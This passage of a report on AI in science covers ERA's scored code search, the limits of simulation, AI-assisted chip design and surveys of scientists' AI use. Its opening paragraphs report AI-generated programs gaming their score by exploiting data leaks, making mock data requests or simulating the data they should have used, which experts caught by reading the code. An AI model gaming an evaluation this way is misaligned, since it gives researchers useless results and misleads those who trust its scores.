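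Cheating is harder to catch. While developing ERA on data-science competitions, Google used one prompt that advised the model to check the data for "potential leaks", such as a column that gives away the answer. Exploiting a leak can win a competition, but in research it produces a useless program. In the COVID-19 work, experts who read the generated code found two problems that a score alone would not reveal: one program made mock requests for outside data, and another simulated the data it was supposed to use.

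When a referee raised the risk of such cheating, the ERA team answered that people must read the code and keep the test data away from the search. They said reading the code takes far less time than inventing the method would have. That may be true for a few winning programs, but careful reading could become the bottleneck if AI produces hundreds of them.

A program can predict well without cheating and still be wrong about causes. In later work on a simulated zebrafish, where the researchers knew the true mechanism, ERA's unrestricted search found models that relied on "statistical shortcuts". It recovered the real mechanism only after the researchers gave it the wiring diagram of the neurons. A model that relies on shortcuts may forecast ordinary activity well but fail to predict what would happen if a drug silenced some of the neurons.

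Many questions have no obvious score. Aygün and colleagues describe how researchers found one for a problem about cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. The researchers wanted an exact formula for the gravitational waves that the strings would emit. ERA proposed formulas, and a computer scored each by comparing it with a slow but precise numerical calculation at random settings. The search found six ways to derive a solution.

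That worked because the researchers could already compute the answer, although they couldn't write it as a formula. No such calculation can show the function of ART, the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found. Aygün and colleagues accept that inventing a score for a new kind of problem takes expertise and creativity, and that users may have to revise the score several times. Inventing and revising scores belongs to the Hypothesis route, so the Software route depends on that route for open-ended questions.

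### When a simulation can replace an experiment

A simulation can replace an experiment only if its errors are small compared with the difference that matters. Suppose a chemist wants to know which of two molecules binds more strongly to a protein. If the binding energies differ by d, and the simulation's error for each molecule is independent with a standard deviation of s, then

chance of picking the right molecule = Φ(d / (s√2))

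where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At room temperature, binding ten times as strongly corresponds to a difference of about 1.36 kilocalories per mole. Suppose that s is 1.0 in the same units. Of this, 0.8 comes from errors in the force field and 0.6 from running the simulation too briefly, which combine as the square root of 0.8² + 0.6². A run four times as long halves only the second error. The figures for s are invented.

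| Change | Error s | Chance of picking the stronger binder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 83% |
| Program or chip four times faster | 0.85 | 87% |
| Program or chip infinitely fast | 0.80 | 89% |
| Force-field error halved, same speed | 0.72 | 91% |

In this example, halving the error in the physics helps more than unlimited speed. The same problem appeared on the Anton computers, where long simulations made most protein models worse. Schrödinger's fourfold gain therefore helps chemists screen more molecules but does not make the force field more accurate.

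An accuracy of 83% is very useful for deciding which molecules to make first, because a wrong choice leads to only one failed test. It is far too low for giving a drug to patients without a trial. Many simulations in biology and chemistry have similar limits, so researchers can use them to choose experiments and raise the hit rate, but not to replace the laboratory.

Simulations can replace more tests where scientists know the equations, can solve them accurately and have already compared the results with measurements under similar conditions. One of ERA's later projects, a search for solar panels that catch more light, comes close to meeting these requirements. It produced a fan of 500 triangles that captures scattered sunlight without its parts shading one another. The optics of sunlight are well understood, so a prototype might add little to the estimate of how much light the fan catches.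 But an engineer would still have to find out whether the fan survives a storm and what it costs to build.

Past comparisons also have to cover the conditions that matter. Dorfman and Brenner describe an ERA model that estimates carbon dioxide in the air every ten minutes from weather-satellite data. A more precise satellite measures the gas directly, but only along a narrow path that it revisits every 16 days. Researchers can check the model along that path and wherever else they have instruments. Elsewhere, they have to assume it is equally accurate, and they can find out only by taking more measurements.

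## Reports from AI-assisted chip design

Engineers know exactly how logic gates behave, so simulation can replace far more testing in chip design than in biology. They also have little choice but to simulate, because a mistake found after tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, can mean buying new photomasks. These plates carry the pattern of each layer of the chip, and a full set for the newest manufacturing process costs more than $30 million, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Software can score a circuit or a layout before tape-out, so chip design suits AI for the same reason as ERA's scorable tasks. Companies have used AI at nearly every step, but most of the figures come from firms that sell chips, AI or design tools.

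### Layout and AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip, a layout method, was the first well-known example of AI-assisted chip design. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method, and *Nature* published a fuller account in 2021. AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays. Poor placement makes the wires between macros longer, which slows the signals.

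AlphaChip treats the problem as a game. It divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. When all of them are down, an ordinary algorithm spreads clusters of smaller components around them. Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward:

reward = −(wirelength + a × density + b × congestion)

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, congestion measures how many wires must pass through the same space, and a and b are weights. The reward stands in for the chip's final speed, power and area, which slower commercial software has to calculate. Over many games, reinforcement learning makes the moves that led to high rewards more likely.

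Engineers can also pre-train AlphaChip on old designs before giving it a new one. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that on one open-source processor, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results that the pre-trained version produced in six.

Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, a chip for AI, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the layouts take hours to make instead of weeks or months, and have shorter wires than layouts by Google's engineers.

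### Whether AlphaChip beats older methods

Critics argue that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, does better. Annealing starts from any layout, gives it a score (lower is better), and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the score, and keeps one that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts high and falls. A change that raises the score by 1 is kept 37% of the time when T is 1, but about once in 22,000 tries when T is 0.1. Accepting bad changes early helps the search escape poor layouts.

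In 2023, a group led from the University of California, San Diego, tested both methods and found no advantage for AlphaChip. Goldie and her co-authors, who led the work on AlphaChip, replied that the group had not run it properly. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reports repeat tests designed to address these objections.

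| Google's objection to the first test | What the critics did in the new one |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had no pre-training | Started from the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, and also pre-trained their own |
| 26 processes gathered experience, against 512 in *Nature* | Used 256 |
| 8 graphics chips, against 16 | Kept 8, with as much data per training step as in *Nature* |
| Training stopped too early | Ran 400 rounds instead of the suggested 200, with extra attempts on large designs |
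| The test designs used old manufacturing processes | Added designs for a 7-nanometre process |

Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip and used far less computing. According to a January 2022 note that Cheng and colleagues found in Google's code release, training from scratch had matched or beaten the published results, which weakens the objection about pre-training.

Google's main evidence is a blind comparison from May 2020. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first tool were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The second result is much harder to explain by luck. But outsiders can't check either result, because the tools' licences forbid public comparisons.

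*Nature* reviewed the paper a second time and upheld it in 2024. Goldie and colleagues also point out that one prominent critic, Igor Markov, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

The critics have the better evidence on public designs, because anyone with the right software licences can repeat their tests. But they have not tested AlphaChip on Google's own chips, and they deliberately left out a newer version that combines it with another placement program. Google's engineers have used more of AlphaChip's layouts in each generation, so the layouts must be good, but annealing might have produced equally good ones. The dispute matters more for the reputation of AI in chip design than for the pace of computing, because if AlphaChip saved two months of a three-year cycle, chips would arrive only 6% sooner.

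### A circuit in Google's TPUs

AlphaEvolve can also rewrite the code that describes a circuit. In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced that engineers had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuits into the next generation of TPUs and now use AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the circuit counterintuitive and efficient, but the company gave no figures for speed, area or power.

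Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve described one such change in more detail. The agent removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and the TPU designers confirmed that the new version was correct. However, according to the paper, ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later step. If this is the circuit that Dean praised, the finished chip would have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

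### A processor from 219 words

Other projects have tried to automate the whole design. Verkor, a start-up, gave its agent Design Conductor a 219-word specification for a simple processor core. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent produced a complete layout in 12 hours. The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote and tested each part. Next, it ran test programs on the simulated core and compared every step with Spike, a simulator used as the reference for correct behavior. Finally, it reworked the circuits until signals passed through them in time.

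The comparison with Spike exposed a serious bug. After a jump to another part of a program, the core kept executing instructions it should have skipped. The agent traced the fault through the simulation records and fixed it. A new kind of chip has no ready-made equivalent of Spike, so someone must first write a program that defines the correct results.

The core reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. On the CoreMark benchmark it scored about the same as an Intel Celeron from 2011. This comparison makes the core look better than it is, because CoreMark is a small program that needs little memory, and the core has no caches, the fast memory that helps a processor run larger programs. Verkor checked the core only in simulation, with a layout based on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory uses.

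The agent made some elementary mistakes. It once wrongly assumed that fewer lines of code would give the signals a shorter path through the chip. When the specification left out a limit on clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower core. Krishna and colleagues therefore think that experienced architects will remain essential, and they estimate that a production chip would need five to ten experts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. They also predict that teams will finish the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Verkor sells the agent, which has not yet built anything nearly that complex.

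Two months later, Verkor reported that a new version of its agent had designed a much larger circuit in 80 hours. The circuit speeds up language models by compressing the data they keep about the text so far. It was designed for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. This time the agent wrote its own specification from a short description and a research paper. But Verkor had too few servers to simulate the circuit on texts longer than 64 tokens (word fragments), and real texts often run to thousands.

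Simulation can't cover every possible input, even for a small circuit. The new version also designed a unit that adds two 32-bit numbers and tested it on 918,000 of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about one in 20 trillion. The agent deliberately chose many of the awkward cases, which makes the test much better than that fraction suggests, but only a mathematical proof could cover every pair. Krishna and colleagues now call human review the main bottleneck.

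Neither Verkor paper reports a fabricated chip. Small AI-written designs have reached silicon before. In 2023, for example, researchers at New York University sent a factory an 8-bit processor whose code GPT-4 had written in conversation with an engineer. The more ambitious designs have mostly stopped at simulation or FPGAs:

- Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. It runs on an FPGA. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project a prototype and a projection.
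- In November a start-up claimed that its AI-designed processor, Frostbite, did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple core. According to Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, the lead falls to 3.83 times on programs that AI had not tuned, and all the tests preceded manufacture.
- Agents in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) improved a processor with the help of 115 simulations but only four runs on a physical board. A person set the goals, suggested the main directions and decided when to stop.

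FPGA tests are better evidence than simulation alone because the circuit runs on real hardware at a useful speed. They still can't show how fast a custom chip would be, how much power it would use or how many of the manufactured chips would work.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The best evidence from a fabricated chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run trained language models. OpenAI says AI helped it get from initial design to tape-out in nine months, but in its June 2026 announcement it credited its models with speeding up only "parts of the design and optimization process". Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, found it unclear how extensively the team had used AI.

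Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware team, has since described engineers launching hundreds of agents overnight to check the design, speed up slow signal paths and reduce the chip's area. The agents read the logs, looked for the cause of each failure, changed the settings and tried again. Ho's account appears in Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, which the consultancy wrote partly with AI.

AI also improved the arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a 56% gain over a human design for one multiplier, and a matrix unit with 10% less area. It does not specify whether the 56% refers to speed, power or area. About 11% more of the smaller matrix units would fit in the same space, but matrix units fill only part of the chip. Adding more of them would also do little to speed up the stage where a model writes its answer, because the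 chip spends much of that stage waiting for data from memory.

The nine months began when engineers started writing the circuit code. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis whom OpenAI invited to test the chip, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. That is still very fast, since Futurum calls 18 to 24 months quick for a chip of this kind. But nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without AI. Broadcom also brought a decade of experience with custom chips and had already developed the packaging technology that joins the processor to its memory.

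The finished chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's comparable systems, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI used a public benchmark, but calculated the figures from each chip's rated power instead of measuring the power the systems drew. Much of the lead probably comes from specialisation and newer memory rather than from AI's part in the design.

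AI made a gain of similar size by writing software. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran on Jalapeño 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. The gain for the whole model would be smaller. But the new code required no manufacturing, and OpenAI could use it as soon as testing was done.

### Agents from the design-tool companies

Most companies can't build their own agents as OpenAI did, and rely on Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for design software. All three now sell agents. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites two products for design and verification announced in February 2026, Cadence's ChipStack AI Super Agent and Siemens's toolkit for Questa One. Synopsys followed in September with Autopilot, which has seven specialised agents. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, expected its general release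 by the end of the year.

The companies mean different things by "autonomous". Downing (2026) observes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that older tools still check all the agents' work. An agent may propose a change to a circuit, but the established software calculates whether the signals arrive in time. This makes the agent's work more trustworthy, but it also means the agent often has to wait for slow simulations.

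Vendors' speed claims deserve caution. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had used DSO.ai, its earlier program for tuning layouts, in 100 commercial tape-outs. It advertised productivity gains of more than threefold and power savings of up to 25%. The number of tape-outs shows that engineers found the program useful, but the productivity and power figures come from selected successes.

### Where a decade of faster chips came from

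Faster design would speed up computing only if chips get faster because of better designs. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimated how much better designs had contributed to a roughly 1,000-fold increase, over about ten years, in the speed at which a single Nvidia chip could run neural networks.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 40% |
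| Instructions that do more work | 12.5x | 37% |
| Newer manufacturing processes | 2.5x | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2x | 10% |

A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about 16 times smaller. A chip also uses energy to read each instruction, and Nvidia spread that energy over more calculations by having one instruction multiply whole blocks of numbers.

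Dally's split suggests that design ideas mattered far more than manufacturing, which is encouraging for the Hardware route. But it probably understates manufacturing's role. Nvidia's chips went from about 7 billion transistors at the start of the period to 80 billion at the end. Without newer manufacturing processes, designers would not have had room for so many extra multipliers.

Some of these gains also can't continue for long. Chips such as Jalapeño already use 4-bit numbers, and halving that twice leaves a single bit. AI would have to find new ideas of similar value, but its reported successes so far are mostly in carrying out designs that people have already chosen.

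Scientists outside AI gained much less from the same chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, the 64-bit arithmetic that many physics simulations need became about 26 times faster over the period, or 51 times faster in programs that can use the newer chip's matrix units.

### Months in design and months in the factory

Much work remains after a chip's design is finished. The table combines an estimate from Tom's Hardware for a processor by the start-up Tachyum with one from TechPowerUp for an Intel processor.

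| Step after tape-out | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Making the photomasks | 1 to 1.5 months |
| Making the first wafers | About 3 months |
| Getting the first chips to run | A few weeks to a month |
| Preparing for volume production | A few months |
| Making and shipping the product | 2 to 3 months |

These add up to roughly nine to twelve months if the first chips work. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin platform both fit this pattern. Jalapeño taped out in late 2025, and its first deployment is due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* reported that Rubin's chips were in the factory, with volume production due the following year. Google's Trillium took longer. Its AlphaChip layouts taped out in October 2022, and cloud customers got general access in December 2024.

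AI can shorten the time after tape-out by preventing mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey commissioned by Siemens, only 14% of projects produced a working chip on the first attempt. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from such findings, but the figure suggests that repeat attempts are common. Each repeat that requires a full new set of masks adds at least four months. An agent that catches a bug that would have forced such a repeat could therefore save more time than one that writes all the code overnight.

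Suppose a chip takes three years, half for design and half for everything after tape-out. If AI makes design ten times faster, the cycle falls from 36 months to 19.8, a speed-up of 1.82x. Instant design would raise the speed-up only to 2x.

The effect on computing depends on whether generations of chips overlap. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, the rate used earlier, a three-year generation brings a gain of about 3.4x. If each design has to wait for the previous chip, that gain now arrives every 19.8 months instead of every 36. If a company already starts a new design every year, each chip arrives 16 months sooner, but the chips still come out a year apart.

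| Case | Yearly gain in computing per dollar | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Design as slow as before | 1.5x | 58x |
| Faster design, overlapping generations | 1.5x, plus a single jump of 1.7x | 100x |
| Faster design, one generation after another | 2.1x | 1,600x |

Large chip companies are closer to the middle row. OpenAI, for instance, was well into developing its second generation and was planning the third before it had deployed the first. The bottom row also assumes that designers keep finding a 3.4x gain for every generation, even though they would have less time to learn from the last one. AI could improve on the middle row by making each design better, for example by testing many more architectures before engineers choose one.

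A 58-fold gain already cuts the ten weeks of computation in the invented laboratory project to about a day, so the 1,600-fold gain in the bottom row could save only one more day. The larger benefit would come through the AI models that run on the same chips.

New chips also need factories, which can take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Packaging capacity is scarce, and Google and Meta also use TSMC's packaging lines. Futurum expects competition for those lines to limit the deployment of Jalapeño more than design did. Chips stay in use for years, so data centres replace them gradually. If a data centre replaces a fifth of its chips with ones twice as fast, its capacity rises by only 20%.

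### Lithography

AI can also be used in chip manufacturing. In lithography, a machine prints the circuit on the wafer, usually by shining light through a photomask. Because the features are so small, the light blurs, and a mask with the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong shape. Computational lithography calculates a distorted mask that prints the intended shape.

Substrate, an American start-up developing a new kind of X-ray lithography machine, applied AlphaEvolve to its simulation software. Google DeepMind reports a "multi-fold" increase in speed, which lets Substrate run much larger simulations, but doesn't give an exact figure or any results from printed wafers. In this example, the Software route is being used to address a bottleneck in the Hardware route.

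Faster calculation saves little time. Nvidia said in 2023 that its new lithography software could prepare a mask overnight instead of in two weeks, but two weeks is only about 1% of a three-year cycle. Larger simulations could matter more if they reduce the number of faulty chips. A factory where 75% of the chips work instead of 60% produces a quarter more working chips from the same wafers.

### Chips for a single science

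Cheaper design might help science most by making specialised chips affordable. Krishna and colleagues estimate that bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million, and argue that many useful chips never get built because too few people would buy them. The Anton machines show how useful such chips can be for molecular dynamics, but few laboratories can pay for their own.

Suppose chemists want 10,000 chips for molecular dynamics, and development costs $400 million, including $30 million for masks. That comes to $40,000 per chip before manufacturing. If AI cuts every development cost except the masks by 90%, the total falls to $6,700 per chip. If design becomes free, the masks still cost $3,000 per chip. Masks for an older manufacturing process are much cheaper, and a specialised chip made with that process can often still outperform a general-purpose chip made with a newer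 one.

Factory capacity is a weaker objection to these chips than to a general increase in computing. If each wafer yields 50 working chips, 10,000 chips need 200 wafers, which a factory that processes 30,000 wafers a month can make in about five hours. Making 10,000 specialized chips for each of fifty sciences would take the factory about ten days. Getting priority is more likely to be the problem, since AI companies buy in bulk and can outbid a group of universities for the newest processes and packaging.

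A specialised chip also ties its users to one method. While a factory is making a chip for traditional weather equations, forecasters may switch to learned simulators that run better on AI chips. Faster design reduces this risk because engineers can choose the method later, but they must still predict what scientists will want about a year after the design goes to the factory.

FPGAs avoid the wait for fabrication because the chip already exists, and a laboratory can load a new circuit in minutes. They are slower than custom chips. Verkor's agent designed an encryption circuit for both, and by its estimates the FPGA version handled over 100 gigabits a second and the custom version over 400. A laboratory that needs a few dozen chips may still be better off with FPGAs this month than with custom chips about four times as fast in a year.

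## Surveys and usage records of working scientists

Most scientists who use AI use a chatbot or a coding assistant, while agents that design chips or run laboratories are still rare. In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a large study of what scientists do with chatbots and coding assistants.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, combined records from Google's Gemini with a survey and an inventory of specialised models such as AlphaFold. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied academics who use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) adds an economic model of how much faster research could become.

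| | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Scientific work within 15 million Gemini interactions | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 sessions on Claude and Claude Code |
| Survey | 637 scientists in the US and UK | 251 of the same scientists | 528 scientists |
| Where the people came from | Online panels | Applicants for a free ChatGPT plan | Mostly life and health scientists who already knew AI |
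| Also included | 2,690 specialised models | | Three scenarios for faster research |

All three companies sell the AI they studied, and all three samples over-represent people who like it. In Google's survey, almost 93% of the scientists used AI at least sometimes. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a wider 2025 survey of researchers in which 58% used AI, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of that survey's American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

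Outsiders can't check the usage records either. To protect privacy, language models sorted the conversations into categories, and the researchers worked from the labels. Anthropic tested the sorting on 5,000 invented conversations, according to 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a detailed Korean summary. The model identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time. Results for broad categories barely changed when the team kept only the sessions labelled with high confidence, so they are safer to use than results for single tasks. By contrast, Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, has released the full text of more than 250,000 queries to its own research tools, according to its *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?*

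### What scientists ask AI to do

Anthropic compared the share of Claude sessions spent on each kind of research work with the share of research time that scientists spend on it. The time estimates come from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks built largely with a language model.

| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
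| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The scientists in Anthropic's survey ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important work for discovery, followed by data gathering. They use Claude least for these two activities, relative to the time they spend on them. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarizes the finding by saying that scientists' use of AI follows what it can do rather than what matters most to them.

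Anthropic had a language model compare research tasks in pairs, judge which suited AI better, and used the results to give each task a score, much like a chess rating. Tasks in the top fifth, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, made up twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share on Claude Code. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which includes purifying mixtures. Tasks scored higher the better they suited reinforcement learning, in which a computer can check or simulate the result and give quick feedback (a correlation of 0.78). These figures come from a Chinese press account, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026).

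The same property made some tasks suitable for ERA and AlphaEvolve, so the agreement is reassuring. But language models produced both the ranking and much of the catalogue behind it, so part of the correlation may just reflect assumptions about science built into the models.

Usage varies even more by field than by task. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions on Claude Code. People who work on AI make up 1.2% of researchers and account for 15.2% of sessions. Computational biologists and computational neuroscientists are also heavy users, while chemists and doctors use Claude less than would be expected from their share of researchers. So far, the Software route has mostly reached fields that already wrote a lot of software.

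OpenAI's scientists used more of their messages for reading and writing than for working with data. Reading and learning made up 28% of an average scientist's research messages, and writing and communication made up 27%. Neither activity clearly belongs to any of the three routes, although reading can lead to hypotheses.

Chatbots also do little of the simulation themselves. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and manuscripts, and specialised models to make predictions, run simulations and generate data. The scientists they surveyed used specialised models about as often as coding assistants. A study of chatbot records alone would therefore miss much of the Software route, including nearly everything that learned simulators do. Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for researchers, may be narrowing this gap. Requests to work out how proteins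 and drug molecules bind were 5.6 times as common among its users as among users of ordinary Claude.

### Who supplies the research idea

OpenAI reports that 68% of the scientists in its study used AI for research ideas, while ideas account for only 4.2% of Claude sessions. These figures are compatible because the first counts scientists and the second counts sessions. A scientist had to send only three messages about research ideas during the whole study to be included in OpenAI's 68%.

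More useful is OpenAI's breakdown of who brought what to the conversation. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) gives the shares of messages about ideas:

- In 36%, the scientist already had an idea and asked ChatGPT to improve it.
- In 35%, the scientist brought a specific question and asked for help with it.
- In 23%, the scientist asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate.
- The remaining 6% fitted none of these.

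People therefore still supply the starting point about three times as often as they ask for one. Liao and colleagues add that scientists ask the AI for proposals mostly when they are exploring a direction. Scientists working on a particular question usually bring it themselves and ask the AI to refine or judge it.

None of the three companies measured whether the AI's proposals were any good. How many AI-generated ideas end up in papers is an important open question, Chris Liao says in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a China Science Daily article by 许 (2026). *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a more direct test of their quality. Honglin Bao, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, sent preprint authors five AI-generated ideas for extending their own work. In a pilot with 400 scientists, some called the ideas thought-provoking and practical,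 while the others saw only plausible, vague sentences. Authors know their own subject better than any outside reviewer, but they may dislike a suggestion because they had already rejected it or because it came from a machine.

### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Scientists in Google's survey said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. OpenAI's scientists estimated that they finish research tasks about 1.9 times as fast with AI. They thought coding would take almost three times as long without it, and developing ideas twice as long.

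The two headline figures could describe the same working week. If a task takes 1.9 times as long without AI, each hour spent on it with AI saves 0.9 hours, so about eight hours of AI-assisted work a week would save seven hours. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speed-up of 1.21x.

OpenAI's figures for single tasks also translate into smaller speed-ups for a whole project. In the invented laboratory project, where coding takes 20 of 100 weeks and hypotheses take 10, coding three times faster and producing hypotheses twice as fast would cut the work to about 82 weeks, a speed-up of 1.22x. The speed-up for the invented computational project would be 1.58x. Coding accounts for most of the gain in both. If scientists estimate their own time correctly, the Software route now saves them more time than the Hypothesis route.

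Scientists may misjudge how AI affects their productivity. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told *Nature* that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at estimating their own productivity, as 许 reports. The best-known evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge the size or direction of the effect.

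Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking still gains more than five. About 45% of OpenAI's respondents said they have to check or correct answers, and in the message records, scientists ask for a correction, check or clarification after about a third of their requests.

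Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the highest share of the time AI saved them on checking, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu. This fits the tests of AI hypotheses, which suggest that checking takes the most time where it needs a laboratory. In such fields the check is often the experiment itself, so better AI would not remove it.

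### A growing pile of untested hypotheses

Google's survey has the most direct evidence on which stage of research slows science. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

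These answers support the view that testing limits progress, but the headlines overstated that support. More than half of the scientists did not report a shift to later stages. Respondents also compared the present with two years ago from memory, and laboratory budgets or staff numbers may have changed over that time.

A long backlog also doesn't show that AI's hypotheses are worth much. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas a month and one of them works. AI then doubles the monthly supply to 20 ideas of the same quality. If the laboratory picks ten at random, it still averages one success a month, and the backlog grows by 120 ideas a year. If it ranked the ideas perfectly, it would pick both good ones and get two successes. Doubling the number of ideas can therefore at most double the hit rate, and only if the laboratory has some way to tell good ideas from bad. Codreanu told Gamble that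 the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. He expects AI to help with the ranking too.

Google DeepMind made a similar argument in July in *Conjecture Machines*, which draws on interviews with ten of its own researchers and engineers. The paper divides research into having ideas, finding the best candidate solution and validating it. It argues that AI agents have made the first two easy, while tests "remain physical and institutional". *Conjecture Machines* also notes that most scientists already had plenty of ideas and needed help choosing between them. This fits the low share of Claude sessions spent on ideas. It does not really contradict the scientists who called ideas the most important part of discovery, because ideas can be important without being scarce.

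One case in the interviews partly supplies a comparison missing from the tests of Co-Scientist. In the liver fibrosis project, Co-Scientist picked three drugs and Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped, and neither of Peltz's did. If all five had been equally likely to work, there would still have been about a 30% chance that both successes were among Co-Scientist's three. This is the right kind of comparison, but it would need many more drugs to show whether Co-Scientist picks better.

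Even mathematicians are starting to face a limit. Thang Luong, who led work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Programs can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to read it to learn a method from it, so the limit slows understanding more than it slows the solving of problems.

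Google DeepMind wants governments to respond by paying for access to agents, preparing public data for them, opening more laboratories to outside users and letting peer reviewers use AI. Google sells agents, so it would profit from the first proposal. Its researchers have less to gain from admitting that their agents' ideas are backlogged, and Google's survey of outside scientists supports their account.

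### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economic model uses the figures on tasks to estimate how much more research each field could produce for the same money. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

The first scenario assumes that AI stays as capable as it is now and that every scientist adopts it. The team treated the survey's five levels of AI involvement, from no use to full automation, as replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the human hours on a task. It then assigned each task a level according to how well the task suits AI. On these assumptions, AI could take over 27% to 52% of a field's research hours, with a median of 38%.

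In the second scenario, AI automates 75% of the work that does not require hands. In the third, it automates all of that work, and people still do all the physical work.

Each scenario uses the same prices. A researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30. The agent needs 0.2 hours to replace an hour of human work, so $6 buys what used to cost $95. If AI takes over a share a of the hours and the budget stays the same, a simple version of the calculation is

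output = 1 / (1 − a + a × 6/95)

This is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time. It gives 1.34x for a 27% share and 1.95x for a 52% share, close to the lowest and highest results in Anthropic's first scenario.

| Field | Today's AI, used by everyone | 75% of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96x | About 8x | 15–16x |
| Statistics | 2.02x | About 7x | 15–16x |
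| Chemistry | 1.41x | 2–3x | 3–4x |

Under the simple formula, automating 75% of the work would give only a 3.4x speedup, so the 8x for computer science would require AI to do about nine tenths of it. The 75% is probably an average across all fields, with a larger share automated in computer science.

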